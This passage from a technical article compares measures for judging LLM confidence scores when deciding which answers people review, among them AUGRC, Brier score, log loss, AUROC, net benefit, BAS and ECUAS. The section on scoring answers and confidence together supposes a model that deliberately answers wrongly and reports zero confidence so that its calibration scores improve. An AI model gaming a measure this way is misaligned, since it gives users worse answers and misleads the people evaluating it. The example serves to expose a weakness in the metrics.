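AUGRC therefore misses the same differences between rankings that AUROC does. Rankings X and Y of 100 answers from the previous section have the same AUGRC, 0.023, as well as the same AUROC. AURC is lower (better) for Y, at 0.027 against 0.030, because Y has no errors among its 72 most confident answers, whereas average precision was better for X. A team that knows its review quota can use the generalized risk at that quota instead of choosing between these summaries. With ten reviews, it is 0.05 for X and 0.10 for Y. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant.

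When used to compare models, AUGRC reflects both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues want this because the choice of confidence method can affect the model itself. However, an accurate model can get a good AUGRC even if its confidence scores are useless. A model that is right 90% of the time has an AUGRC of 0.05 with random confidence scores, almost as good as the 0.045 that signal B reaches with a perfect ranking. Users of the 90% model do receive few errors, but its confidence scores don't help reduce them.

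### How much the choice matters in practice

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods on six sets of images, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. The methods ranged from the model's highest class probability to scores from specially trained networks. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six data sets. The order under each measure was stable across 500 random resamples of the test images, so the researchers attribute the changes to the measures rather than to chance.

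AURC was misleading on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, in the same way as for systems D and E. One method had a worse AURC than another despite higher accuracy and a better ranking. Four of its 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its selective risk. Both methods' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may have heavily penalised some correct answers.

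The top-three result doesn't show how much a team would lose by choosing with AURC, because some of the methods were nearly tied. On the house-number images, nine of the 13 methods had an AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00347, so a tiny change can alter their order. The size of the effect for LLM answers is also unknown, because all the data were images with a fixed set of labels.

LLM researchers have started to report AUGRC. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train models so that sampled answers agree when they are correct and differ when they are wrong. They tested three small models on four question sets and measured both AUGRC and the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. Their method had the best average on both measures for all three models.

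For Llama-3.1-8B, the new method raised average AUROC from 0.767 to 0.834 compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, but AUGRC barely improved, from 0.212 to 0.210. AUGRC also depends on accuracy, and the new method's lower average accuracy, about 43% versus 45%, offset much of the gain in ranking. A reader who saw only AUGRC could miss that the confidence scores had become considerably better at separating correct from incorrect answers.

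Choosing between signals with AUGRC can require many labels. Two signals on the same answers have the same accuracy whatever the labels are, but their AUGRC depends on where each signal ranks the errors. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) calculates how many labels are enough to be certain which candidate would win if every answer were labelled. In ten tests with image classifiers and 10,000 labels each, finding the best confidence score took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC reduced this to between 50% and 67%. These percentages are high because the choice must be correct for every possible value of the missing labels. A team that accepts a statistical estimate can use fewer labels.

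### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Coverage at a 5% error rate is usually not a guarantee about future answers. *The Score Granularity Gap* picks the best threshold using the labels of the test answers, and describes the resulting coverage as an upper bound. The same threshold may give an error rate above 5% on new answers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) allows for this. A team chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure then searches for a threshold on a set of labelled answers:

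1. Sort the labelled answers by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for bad luck in the sample.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold that accepts more answers. Otherwise, try a higher one.

Each try halves the remaining range, so searching a thousand labelled answers takes about ten tries. Any of the ten limits could be wrong by chance, so each is allowed a failure probability of only δ/10. All ten then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever threshold the search ends with.

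Suppose the target is 5% and δ is also 5%. If a threshold accepts 600 of the thousand labelled answers and 12 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 4%, so the threshold passes. With 24 errors, the observed rate would be 4%, still below the target, but the upper limit would be about 6.5%, so the threshold would fail.

Strict error limits require many labels. Even if every accepted answer is correct, the team needs at least 104 of them to guarantee a 5% limit on the error rate, and 528 to guarantee a 1% limit. Signal B's seven accepted answers are all correct, but they would only guarantee a limit of about 35%, even if the team had fixed a single threshold in advance.

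The method doesn't guarantee any particular coverage. With a signal like A, no threshold would meet a 5% target, and people would have to review everything. Better signals allow useful coverage. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could accept almost 60% of the images and guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 98% of those accepted.

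The same approach works for LLM judges. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi accept a judge's verdict only if its confidence meets a threshold chosen on human-labelled examples, and otherwise send the case to a stronger judge. Their method's guarantee concerns agreement with people, so it carries over any mistakes the human labellers make.

All such guarantees assume that the labelled answers are a random sample from the same source as future answers. A new type of document, a new prompt or an updated model can break this assumption. The labelled answers must also be separate from those used to train the confidence score.

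Even when these conditions hold, the limit applies to the average over all accepted answers, so the error rate on hard questions can be much higher. If 90% of accepted answers are to easy questions, with a 1% error rate, and 10% are to hard questions, with a 30% error rate, the overall error rate is 3.9%, which meets a 5% limit.

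## Which measure fits a review quota, and which fits a cost threshold?

A team can set a review threshold from an error limit or by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an uncaught error. If it knows both costs, it can calculate the cost of using each confidence signal and check which standard measures rank the signals the same way.

### What a review decision costs

Suppose an undetected error costs 1, a review costs c, which is less than 1, and reviewers find and fix every error, which real reviewers don't. Accepting an answer unread has an expected cost equal to its probability of being wrong, while a review costs c either way. People should therefore review an answer when its probability of error exceeds c, that is, when its confidence is below 1 − c. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this cost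 model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings, where a precaution has a fixed cost and prevents a larger loss.

If c is 0.25, people review every answer with a confidence below 0.75. On the ten answers from the earlier example, the costs are as follows:

| Signal | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
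| B after recalibration | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

Reviewing everything without any signal also costs 2.5, and reviewing nothing costs 3.0. Signals A and B therefore save nothing here, and C is the only raw signal that lowers the cost. Recalibrating B's scores to 1 and 0 gives it by far the lowest cost, though a mapping learned from separate data might do worse.

With a quota of three, the reviews cost 0.75 whichever signal the team uses. Reviewers miss an average of 2.1 errors with A, none with B and 1.5 with C, which brings the total costs to 2.85, 0.75 and 2.25. B is the best signal under the quota and C is the best under the threshold, but if the team can recalibrate first, B is best under both.

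Under a threshold, the order also depends on c:

| Cost of a review | A | B | C | Knowing which answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

At a review cost of 0.03, the raw signal B is perfect, because the threshold of 0.97 happens to fall between its two scores. At a review cost of 0.10, the threshold is 0.90, which is below both scores, and B is the worst signal.

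### Measures for a known quota or a known cost

Even someone who knew which answers were wrong would have to pay for three reviews. Regret is the cost beyond that minimum, and it has two sources. Reviewing a correct answer wastes c. Missing an error costs 1 when a review would have cost c, so it adds 1 − c. The regret per answer is therefore

R(c) = c × (share correct and reviewed) + (1 − c) × (share wrong and accepted).

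At a review cost of 0.25, the cost above the minimum is 0.175 for A, 0.225 for B and 0.125 for C. Each value is 0.075 below the signal's total cost per answer, so both measures rank the signals in the same order. Models with different accuracy have different minimum costs, so a team choosing between models should compare total costs instead.

Under a quota, c drops out of the comparison. If K reviews find F of the W errors, the total regret is c(K − F) + (1 − c)(W − F), which simplifies to

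cK + (1 − c)W − F.

Only F depends on the signal. As Flores and colleagues point out, the signal that finds the most errors therefore has the lowest total cost at any review cost, and it also has the highest precision and recall at K. A team with a fixed quota doesn't need to know what an error costs, but it does need at least K answers worth reviewing. In an easy batch where only two answers have a probability of error above c, the third review costs more than it is expected to save.

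Under a threshold with a known c, medical researchers use net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe it as putting benefits and harms on one scale by means of an exchange rate. Applied to triage, the formula is

net benefit = (share wrong and reviewed) − c/(1 − c) × (share correct and reviewed).

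At a review cost of 0.25, the exchange rate is 1/3, so three needless reviews cancel out the benefit of finding one error. The net benefit is 0.067 for A, 0 for B, 0.133 for C and 0.3 for recalibrated B. Reviewing nothing always scores 0. Net benefit equals the share of wrong answers minus R(c)/(1 − c), so at any given review cost it ranks signals in the same order as regret.

The accuracy of the review decisions is the special case where c is 1/2. It gives a needless review the same weight as a missed error, and few teams would agree with that weighting.

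### When the review cost is uncertain

A team often has to choose a signal before it knows what a missed error will cost, or choose one signal for several uses with different costs. In either case, it can average the regret over possible values of c. The Brier score and log loss are both averages of this kind.

People review an answer with confidence r whenever the review cost c is below 1 − r. If the answer is correct, the regret is c, which integrates to (1 − r)²/2 over costs from 0 to 1 − r. If the answer is wrong, people miss the error whenever c is above 1 − r, and the regret of 1 − c integrates to r²/2 over those costs. These are half the Brier penalties, so regret averaged uniformly over review costs from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score.

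Flores and colleagues state this result without the factor of one half, although the proof in their appendix ends with twice the average regret. The factor doesn't affect any ranking, but it matters when reading a Brier score as a cost. Signal B's score of 0.271 means an average regret of 0.135 per answer, in units of one missed error.

Dividing the regret at each review cost c by c(1 − c) before adding it up gives log loss, with no extra factor. A correct answer contributes the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to 1 − r, which is −ln r. A wrong answer contributes the integral of 1/c from 1 − r to 1, which is −ln(1 − r). According to Flores and colleagues, Shuford, Albert and Massengill first wrote proper scores as integrals in 1966, and Mark Schervish recognised in 1989 that the integral runs over yes/no decisions with different costs.

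Choosing between the Brier score and log loss therefore means choosing which review costs matter. The Brier score puts half its weight on reviews that cost more than half as much as a missed error, and only 10% on reviews that cost less than a tenth as much. Log loss gives nearly equal weight to cost ratios from 0.001 to 0.01 and from 0.01 to 0.1, while the Brier score gives the second range ten times the weight of the first. When reviews cost much less than errors, log loss is closer to the decisions people face. It also gives weight to costs closer to zero than any team would encounter, which is why one wrong answer at a confidence of 1 makes it infinite.

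These weights explain why the two scores ranked the calibrated signals X and Y differently. Each signal described a thousand answers with 100 errors. Y is better for a team whose reviews cost 0.1 times as much as an error. With X, people review 50 answers and miss 50 errors, for a total cost of 55. With Y, they review 120 and miss 22, for a total of 34. At a review cost of 0.5, the totals are 75 for X and 82 for Y. The two signals cost the same at 0.4. The Brier score puts 60% of its weight on review costs above 0.4 and ranks X higher, while log loss puts more weight on low review costs and ranks Y higher.

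### The case against the Brier score in medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) object to this weighting in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine surgeons who must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumour. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing healthy nodes does little harm, but missing a spread lets the cancer return. One test detects 95% of the spreads but gives a false positive for 50% of the patients whose cancer hasn't spread. The other detects only 50% of the spreads but gives a false positive for just 5% of the patients whose cancer hasn't spread.

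The second test has a much better Brier score than the first, 0.14 against 0.41, if a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. If the probabilities are instead the actual shares of spreads among positive and negative results, the second test still scores better, but only by 0.117 to 0.139. Assel and colleagues use a threshold of 5%, which implies that a missed spread is 19 times as bad as a needless operation. At that threshold the first test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098.

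The same numbers could describe two tests for flagging LLM answers when 200 in every thousand are wrong. If a review costs 0.05 and a missed error costs 1, the first test would flag 590 answers for review and miss 10 errors, for a total cost of 39.5. The second would flag 140 and miss 100, for a total of 107. Reviewing all thousand answers would cost 50, and reviewing none would cost 200. Yet the Brier score is worse for assuming that every answer is wrong (0.80) than for assuming that none is (0.20).

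Assel and colleagues found the same problem with poorly calibrated models. They compared two models with the same ranking, one that overestimated risk and one that underestimated it. The underestimating model had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the overestimating model had the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). They conclude that researchers should judge clinical value by decision-based measures such as net benefit.

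Their examples show that an average over all review costs can give the wrong answer for a particular cost. They don't show that the Brier score averages regret incorrectly. Net benefit avoids this problem, but it requires a single threshold. Averaging it over several thresholds is awkward because dividing by 1 − c changes the unit at each threshold.

### Averaging over plausible costs only

Flores and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to average regret over a range of review costs that someone in the field considers plausible. Call the ends of the range a and b. Let e be the answer's probability of error, 1 − r, moved to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. Each answer then contributes

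- (e² − a²)/2 if it is correct
- ((1 − e)² − (1 − b)²)/2 if it is wrong.

Dividing the average of these contributions by b − a gives the average regret over the range. When the range is 0 to 1, this is again half the Brier score.

The log-loss version spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of c. A correct answer contributes ln((1 − a)/(1 − e)) and a wrong one ln(b/e), and the divisor is the log-odds of b minus the log-odds of a. In the paper, the first formula lacks the factor of one half and the second has the wrong sign on its logarithms.

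The ten answers show how much the range matters. The table gives the average regret per answer:

| Range of review costs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.088 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.185 | 0.210 | 0.130 |
| 0 to 1 (half the Brier score) | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.092 |

Signal B is perfect in the first range and the worst in the second. A and C tie in both ranges, because at those costs people would review all ten answers with either signal. C's advantage in the Brier score comes entirely from review costs between 0.2 and 0.5.

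The restricted score is proper, but not strictly proper. If the highest plausible review cost is 0.2, an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong needs a review at any plausible cost, and so does one with a 60% chance. Reporting one probability as the other doesn't change the score. This suits triage, since a model's confidence has to be accurate only near the thresholds people might use.

In the lymph-node example, restricting the range to between 5% and 20% reverses the order of the two tests, with an average regret of 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one. Flores and colleagues also reran the whole simulation, with eight tests and models, and the restricted Brier score ranked them in nearly the same order as net benefit at 5%. But the rerun can't be an exact reproduction, because its supposedly well-calibrated model has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates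 risk (0.17 against 0.15). That is impossible if the two models differ only in calibration.

Their main example with real data concerns tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about whether a woman should take it once her risk reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four risk models on a large screening data set. Two were logistic regressions, and two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one XGBoost model during training to suit a decision threshold of 2%.

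| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score restricted to 1.66%–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, modified for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score overall, but in the range of thresholds that doctors care about, its score is 18% better than the others'. Log loss shows the same reversal. The advantage holds under moderate changes to the ends of the range but disappears as the range widens. This is a single comparison on one data set, and the winning model would be a poor choice for anyone with a much higher threshold. Still, it shows that a team can reject the best signal for its own costs if it relies on a score that averages over everyone's costs.

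*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) weights costs with a smooth curve instead of a range with hard limits. The curve peaks at the cost an expert considers most likely. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8 peaks at 0.125 and puts 98% of its weight on costs below 0.5. Flores and colleagues prefer a plain range because experts can usually say which thresholds are too low or too high, but find it hard to say how spread out the weights should be.

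### Which costs does AUROC assume?

AUROC is also an average of regret if the scores are calibrated. Pick one answer at random and set the review cost to its probability of error. People then review every answer with lower confidence than this one and accept every answer with higher confidence. A second random answer adds to the regret in two cases:

- It is correct but has lower confidence than the first, so people review it needlessly at a cost of c.
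- It is wrong but has higher confidence than the first, so people miss it at an extra cost of 1 − c.

Because the scores are calibrated, c is also the probability that the first answer is wrong, and 1 − c the probability that it is correct. Each case therefore amounts to drawing one correct and one wrong answer with the wrong one ranked as more confident. If p is the share of correct answers, each case has a probability of p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC), so

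average regret = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC).

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, derived this formula and argued that it makes AUROC incoherent. The review costs in the average come from the signal's own scores, so each signal faces different costs. The ten answers make this easy to see once all three signals are calibrated:

| Signal | Review costs in the average | Average regret | AUROC |
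|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 always | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.17 (60% of the weight) and 0.50 (40%) | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| B | 0 (70%) and 1 (30%) | 0 | 1 |

For A, a review always costs 0.30. For B, a review costs either nothing or as much as an error. But the cost of a reviewer's time and the harm from a wrong answer don't depend on which confidence signal a team uses. Hand compares letting these costs vary with the signal to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

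His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every signal. By default, the weight at each review cost c is 6c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5. He rejects equal weights because they treat extreme and moderate costs as equally likely. The H measure also assumes that people choose the best threshold for each cost, which has the same effect as recalibrating the scores. It ranges from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one, and is 0 for A, 0.13 for C and 1 for B. Like AUROC, it doesn't show that B's raw scores are badly wrong.

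The default weights don't suit triage well. Only 2.8% of the weight is on cases where a review costs less than a tenth as much as an error, compared with 10% for the Brier score. Hand himself recommends different weights for anyone who knows which kind of mistake is worse.

### The reply to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's assumption that people always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many users don't know how to find it, and the best threshold on the validation data may not be the best on new data.

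In their version, the review cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen answer, whatever the cost. They also double all the costs, which puts the loss on the same scale as an error rate. (With doubled costs, the uniform average in the previous derivation is the whole Brier score rather than half.) The expected loss is then

2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + (p² + (1 − p)²)/2.

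The second term is the same for every signal on the same answers, so AUROC ranks signals by their expected loss under a shared distribution of costs. On the ten answers, the loss is 0.29 for B, 0.42 for C and 0.50 for A. Even B, which ranks the answers perfectly, has some loss because a random threshold usually falls in the wrong place.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate ...*, derive in effect the same formula as Flach and colleagues but still call AUROC incoherent. They average the share of correct decisions rather than the loss, and the two averages add up to 1. The two groups disagree about what it means to use the same thresholds for every signal. Flach and colleagues treat a threshold as a position in the ranking, and every position is equally likely whichever signal produced the ranking. Hand and Anagnostopoulos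 treat it as a probability, such as 0.9, and the probabilities at those positions differ between signals.

Hand's objection to AUROC applies to a team with a cost threshold, because the cost determines a probability cutoff. It doesn't apply to a team with a review quota, whose cutoff is a position in the ranking. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUROC is coherent when investigators can look at only a certain share of cases, as in medical screening and fraud detection.

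They still doubt that AUROC is useful in those cases, because it gives every possible quota equal weight. When the quota is known, they recommend counting errors at that quota. This leaves AUROC with a narrow role, for teams that will use a quota but have little idea how large it will be.

### Matching the measure to the rule

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give a general recipe for choosing a measure. Start from what is known about the conditions of use, apply the method of setting thresholds that fits this knowledge, and compare the expected losses. Flores and colleagues turn the choice into two questions. Can people decide about each answer separately, or do the answers compete for a fixed number of reviews? And is the threshold or quota known when the team chooses a signal? In the terms of triage, their recommendations are as follows:

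| Review rule | Value known | Value uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | Net benefit | Brier score or log loss |
| Quota | Precision or recall at K | AUROC or AUPRC |

They also list accuracy in the first cell, but only as the special case where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When decisions use a threshold and the costs are uncertain, they recommend averaging only over plausible costs.

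The measures in the top row use the scores as given, so a team that plans to recalibrate should do so before calculating them. Otherwise, at a review cost of 0.25, it would reject signal B, which could have the lowest cost of the three after recalibration. The quota row doesn't need this step unless sources with different recalibration mappings share a queue.

Calibration error doesn't belong in the table. Signal A has the lowest ECE on the ten answers, but under the quota and at every review cost in the earlier table, it at best ties with C for the lowest total cost. Ahmadian cites a general result by Schneider and colleagues (2026) that measures such as ECE can't be aligned with costs that add up answer by answer. A team can still use ECE to check whether its scores need recalibrating before it applies a cost threshold.

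Flores and colleagues also examined which measures researchers report. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku read 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024: ICML, on machine learning in general, FAccT, on fairness and accountability, and CHIL, on health. Among papers that classify cases into two groups, the shares that reported each measure were:

| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
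| AUROC | not stated | not stated | 78.8% |
| AUPRC | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUROC was the second most common measure at ICML and FAccT, after accuracy. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scores such as the Brier score. The researchers consider this a mismatch because they think most real decisions are independent and have uncertain thresholds. The counts are fairly reliable, since a stronger model confirmed the pattern and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The evidence for a mismatch is weaker. The stronger model classified nearly all the papers as involving independent decisions, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because the judgement required more complex reasoning. Their argument may also apply less to triage of LLM answers, where limited reviewer time makes quotas common.

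### When answers arrive one at a time

A quota rule needs a batch of answers to rank. If a chatbot or claims system has to release each answer within seconds, it can't wait for a batch, so the team has to apply its quota as a threshold. To review 20% of the answers, the team finds the confidence score that 20% of recent answers fell below and reviews every new answer under that score. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also describe screening this way, with the threshold set so that a chosen share of cases lies beyond it.

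Unlike a cost threshold, a quota threshold doesn't require the scores to be probabilities, because it is set from the distribution of the scores rather than from c. But their distribution has to remain stable. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold marks off the lowest 20%, or 200 reviews per thousand answers. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, perhaps after a model update, the number of reviews drops to 90 per thousand. If they fall by the same amount, it rises to 366.

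AUROC can't reveal this problem, because shifting all the scores together leaves it unchanged. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) gives fast methods for updating AUROC as data points are added or removed, but a team that uses a threshold to meet a review quota also has to track the share of answers that score below it. Measuring that share requires no labels, so the team can check it every day and move the threshold when the share drifts.

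The daily workload varies even when scores are stable. If 100 answers arrive each day and each has a 20% chance of falling below the threshold, the team will have between 12 and 28 reviews on most days. A team that can handle exactly 20 will have too many on 44% of days. It can lower the threshold and leave some capacity unused, or let answers wait in a short queue. If users can accept the delay, the team can hold answers for an hour and rank them as a small batch.

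When scores have few distinct values, a threshold can also reach only a few review rates. With signal C, it can send none, 40% or all of the answers to reviewers. To review 30%, the team would have to send each answer scored 0.5 to reviewers with probability 3/4. This random selection serves the same purpose as tie-breaking in a batch quota.

To test a signal for this use, a team should set the threshold on answers from one period, apply it to answers from a later period, and report the number of reviews and the errors found. Recall at K on a complete batch fixes the number of reviews at K, so it doesn't show drift in the scores.

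## Can one score judge the answers and the confidence together?

A team choosing between two models needs to know how good their answers are as well as how good their confidence is. Measures of confidence can't settle this, because they use each model's own errors as labels. Estienne and colleagues liken the comparison to testing two systems on different data sets.A model that answers every question wrongly on purpose and reports a confidence of 0 even gets a perfect Brier score. A milder version shows the same problem. Signal C gives four of the ten answers a confidence of 0.5, and two of those four are correct. Suppose the model replaced these four answers with nonsense and reported 0 for each:

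| Measure | Original answers | Four deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| Log loss | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Three of the four confidence measures improve and the fourth stays the same, even though the model now gets two more questions wrong. Two papers from spring 2026 propose scores that avoid this problem by measuring what someone gains or loses by using the model.

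### A score for answering or abstaining

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, derive the Behavioral Alignment Score from a choice between using an answer and abstaining. In triage, abstaining means sending the answer to a reviewer. Each user has a threshold t and accepts an answer if its confidence r is at least t. The payoffs are:

- 1 for accepting a correct answer
- −t/(1 − t) for accepting a wrong answer
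- 0 for abstaining.

At a threshold of t = 0.9, accepting a wrong answer loses 9 points, so one error cancels out nine correct answers. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score from accepting it is q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when q is above t, so t is the right threshold for a user who knows the true probability.

BAS averages the payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Users accept the answer at every threshold up to r, so a correct answer earns 1 over a range of length r and scores r. A wrong answer scores

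−∫₀ʳ t/(1 − t) dt = r + ln(1 − r).

A confident error can lower BAS without limit, but a correct answer never scores below 0, even at low confidence. If the confidence is 0 for every answer, every user abstains and BAS is 0. A model's highest possible BAS is its accuracy, which it reaches with a confidence of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. A model that answers everything correctly with full confidence therefore scores 1.

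The score is also strictly proper. If the true probability is q, the expected score is r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope, 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only when r equals q.

On the ten answers, BAS is 0.380 for signal C, 0.339 for A and 0.079 for B, which is the same ranking the Brier score and log loss give. Replacing four of C's answers with deliberate errors lowers its BAS to 0.319, whereas the same change improved its Brier score.

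### The average cost of using a model

Estienne and colleagues propose ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), a score based on costs instead of payoffs, so lower values are better. As before, an accepted error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and users reject an answer if c is below 1 − r. Because c may vary between users, ECUAS averages the cost over values of c from 0 to 1 with the weight (n + 1)cⁿ⁻¹. A higher n puts more weight on higher values of c. The researchers recommend n = 0 when accepting an error would have severe consequences.

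When n is above 0, the rejections contribute (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹, whether the answer is right or wrong. A wrong answer also adds the penalty for accepting it at all the higher values of c, which is (n + 1)/n × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). When n is 0, the two terms are 1 − r and −ln(1 − r).

| Score | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECUAS, n = 0 | 1 − r | 1 − r − ln(1 − r) |
| BAS | r | r + ln(1 − r) |
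| ECUAS, n = 1 | (1 − r)² | 1 + r² |
| Brier score | (1 − r)² | r² |

The first row is 1 minus the second, so ECUAS with n = 0 equals 1 − BAS. The two groups published a month apart and reached the same score from opposite directions. The third row exceeds the fourth by 1 for each wrong answer, so ECUAS with n = 1 equals the Brier score plus the error rate.

The second identity holds in the researchers' results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With one source of confidence, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B had a Brier score of 0.132 and an error rate of 0.251, which add up to 0.383. The reported ECUAS is 0.382. The sum is within 0.001 of the reported ECUAS for all twelve combinations of model and confidence source.

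Both identities are exact only for open-ended answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the most probable option has a probability of at least 0.25, so ECUAS excludes values of c above 0.75 and rescales the rest.

The error rate appears in the sum because even someone with perfect confidence scores would have to reject the wrong answers. Each rejection has cost c, which averages to exactly 1 under these weights for any n. The rest of ECUAS is regret, the extra cost of imperfect confidence. Every version of ECUAS is therefore the error rate plus a proper score for the confidence.

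### Choosing between models with different answers

Since ECUAS measures the total cost of using a model, it can compare models that give different answers. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, while another is right 70% of the time but gives its right answers a confidence of 1 and its wrong answers a confidence of 0. Which model scores better depends on the weight.

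| Model | ECUAS, n = 1 | ECUAS, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy, constant confidence | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 70% accuracy, perfect confidence | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The second model is cheaper if a review costs less than a third as much as a missed error, and the first is cheaper otherwise. Setting n to 0 gives more weight to cases where reviews are cheap, so the second model gets the better score.

The deliberate errors in signal C's answers also matter only when a review costs more than half as much as an error, because people would otherwise have used the four answers with a confidence of 0.5. When reviews cost less than that, people would check those answers anyway, so replacing them with nonsense changes nothing. This assumes that correcting nonsense takes a reviewer no longer than correcting a plausible attempt, which may be false when the reviewer has to write the answer from scratch.

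A single total also doesn't show whether a model's answers or its confidence should improve. Subtracting the error rate from the total leaves the part due to confidence. For BAS, the equivalent is accuracy minus BAS, which is 0 when the confidence is perfect.

### Do other scores lack a basis in decisions?

Wu and colleagues compare BAS with five other measures, including the Brier score and log loss, and list it as the only one with a decision-theoretic derivation. This is wrong, because the Brier score and log loss are also averages of regret over review decisions. The three differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold:

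| Measure | Weight on regret at threshold t |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 |
| Accuracy minus BAS | 1/(1 − t) |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) |

A threshold of t corresponds to treating a review as 1 − t times as bad as an error. BAS and log loss both give a large weight to thresholds near 1, where a review is much less bad than an error. Log loss also gives a large weight to thresholds near 0, where a review is almost as bad as the error it would prevent.

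In one example from the BAS paper, a model gives one correct and one wrong answer. One confidence signal assigns 0.999 to both answers, and another assigns 0.001 to both. Log loss is 3.45 for both signals, but BAS is −2.45 for the first and slightly above 0 for the second. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1. Users of the first signal would accept both answers and lose 1, while users of the second would review both and lose 0.2. BAS therefore suits triage better than log loss does when a review counts for much less than an error, but this advantage comes from its weights.

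Users can also change those weights. A weight of 3t², which emphasises high thresholds, lowers GPT-4o's BAS on medical questions from 0.70 to 0.47, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 0.76 to 0.60.

### Twelve models on three benchmarks

Wu and colleagues asked twelve LLMs for an answer and a confidence in a single prompt. The questions came from SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), MedQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA answers, and human reviewers agreed with all 200 of the verdicts they checked. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

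On MedQA, every model had a positive BAS, between 0.39 and 0.76, and ECE was between 2.6% and 14.2%. On SimpleQA, every BAS was negative and ECE was between 49.0% and 84.2%. A negative BAS means that, averaged over thresholds, users who relied on the confidence would do worse than users who sent every answer to a reviewer. The table shows the SimpleQA results for half of the models and adds the difference between accuracy and BAS.

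| Model | Accuracy | BAS | Accuracy minus BAS | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 0.78 | 52.7% |
| GPT-oss | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.78 | 58.5% |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | −0.90 | 1.23 | 60.1% |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 1.46 | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | −2.97 | 3.16 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 3.95 | 84.2% |

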